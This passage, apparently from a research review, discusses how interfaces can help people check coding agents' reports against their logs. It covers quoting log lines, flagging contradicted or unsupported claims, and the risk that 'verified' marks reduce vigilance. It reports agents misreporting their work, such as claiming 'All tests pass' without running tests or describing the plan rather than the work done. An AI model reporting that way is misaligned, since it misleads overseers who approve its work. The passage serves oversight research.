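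Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict removed the benefit. People did better when the verdict was right but worse when it was wrong. With quotations alone, they did no worse on the sentences the fact-checker had misjudged. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) had already compared retrieved passages with ChatGPT's explanations, and Jain and colleagues credit it with the observation that passages avoid this over-reliance.

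For the production response time, the report could therefore print the relevant line of entry 61, including the server's name. A reader who sees "148 ms" beside "staging" can easily notice the contradiction, as with Theta's answer about Brazil. Quoting whole entries would make the contradiction harder to notice, though. One of Xu and colleagues' participants described the inline quotes as "a big wall of text". A line or two with a link to the rest of the entry seems a reasonable compromise.

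The agent shouldn't choose the quotation alone. A participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study complained that citations force the reader to follow the agent's path. A checker can add the strongest conflicting log entry, which in this example is the production benchmark of 171 ms in entry 64.

Evidence on showing readers both sides is mixed. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two most likely answers improved by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right, with no significant change on the others. But Jain and colleagues found no benefit from showing two full arguments for opposite verdicts. Two short log lines are easier to compare than two arguments, so the first result may be more relevant here, but nobody has tested this with logs.

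### Showing what the checker found

A single warning label hides differences that affect what should happen next. If the log contradicts a claim, someone needs to correct the report. If the log doesn't support a claim, the agent may need to do more work. If the checker couldn't test a claim, the reader has to look for evidence elsewhere or accept the uncertainty. For the web-service report, the display might look like this.

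| Claim | State | Evidence to show |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 files were reviewed | Contradicted | The agent opened 31; names of the other nine |
| The production response time is 148 ms | Contradicted | Entry 61 is from staging; entry 64 gives 171 ms |
| All tests pass | Unsupported | Tests passed in entry 88; the code changed in entry 93 |
| There are no hard-coded credentials | Unsupported | The search covered one folder out of five |
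| The on-call engineer was notified | Could not be checked | No message in the log, which may not record every channel |

Participants in the second agent study asked for a distinction between missing and conflicting information. One ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent couldn't find, whereas the other two formats suggested confidence "when there really wasn't any". However, no study here compared showing the two problems separately with showing a single warning, so it isn't known whether separating them helps people find more errors.

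Claims about outcomes need particular care. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe a report that stated "All tests pass" when the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. They suggest marking any outcome claim that no action in the log verified. A link to that search would look relevant, and a hurried reader might take it for a test run.

Adding more labels can also reduce trust in sound claims. In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting the AI's confidence made people trust answers less, even when some of the highlighting showed high confidence. Readers may treat any sign of uncertainty as a warning and read "not verified" as "false". Each label should therefore come with a short reason, such as "the search covered one folder".

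### Unmentioned events and the order of flags

*Traceable Text* lets readers hold down a key to highlight every source passage that the summary covers. The unhighlighted text is what the summary leaves out, so this could help readers notice omissions such as the deleted cache directory. It works for a short medical note, but coding agents' reports mention so few actions that most of a log would stay unhighlighted. The harness's own list of deletions and outgoing messages would be more practical.

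Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work it did. A reader who remembers approving the plan may find such a report especially convincing. An interface can counter this by listing planned steps that have no matching log entry.

The order of the flags matters because people don't check everything. In the third agent study, participants often made easy checks, verifying arithmetic or comparing a screenshot with the text, and missed errors elsewhere. One participant expected to check only some of a long list of requirements. If the flags follow the order of the report, a reader may spend the available time on a minor item near the top.

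Sorting claims by consequence means asking what would happen if someone approved the work and the claim were false. In the example, untested code going live and an engineer never getting a message probably matter more than a 23 ms error. The deleted directory might come first if other programs were using it. There is little evidence for sorting this way. One participant suggested sorting the agent's assumptions by importance, but none of these studies tested the idea.

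### The effect of a "verified" mark

A "verified" mark may lead readers to stop checking. The third agent study is consistent with this concern, since the interface with green marks made people more confident when they missed errors. One participant said they could "shut [their] brain off" with such systems. Jain and colleagues' later experiments are more worrying, because after the pool of raters had gained practice, the quotations no longer helped, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made people less accurate than they were without assistance.

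The usual reply is that people rarely read logs carefully without help. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews with 17 developers who relied on spot checks and rules of thumb, and a small study in which four engineers paid less attention as a task went on. Even careful readers miss a lot, as the medical summaries and the 11 errors missed in the plain agent interface show.

A simple calculation shows when a mark does more harm than good. Let d be the share of errors that the checker flags, and r the share of the remaining errors that the reader finds. If the reader acts on every flag, the two together catch

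d + (1 − d)r.

Suppose the reader alone would find 54% of errors, as in the agent study, and the checker flags 60%. If the reader keeps looking just as carefully, together they catch about 82%. If the marks make the reader stop looking, r is 0 and they catch 60%, which is far below 82% but slightly better than the reader alone. If the checker flagged only 40%, the same loss of attention would leave the reader worse off than with no checker.

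Almost any checker is an improvement for a reader who would have found only 10% of errors. The calculation assumes that the errors a checker misses are no easier for people to find than the rest. If people are good at finding those errors, such as a claim that is technically true but misleading, losing their attention does more harm.

Jain and colleagues' work also suggests a way to divide checking between software and people. Their fact-checker alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. Accuracy reached 91.3% when they used the fact-checker's verdict where its confidence was high and a majority vote of people shown quotations for the rest. A log checker could likewise handle exact matters, such as whether a file was opened, and send disputed claims to a person with the log entries but without its verdict. This depends on the checker's confidence being lower when it is likely to be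 wrong.

Readers can also misinterpret a mark that doesn't show what was checked. Xu and colleagues' green underline meant only that a quote closely matched its source, but a reader could easily think it meant the statement was true. The label "Verified" beside "all tests pass" could mislead readers in the same way. "120 of 120 tests passed in entry 88; code edited afterwards" takes up little more space and shows the reader what still needs checking.
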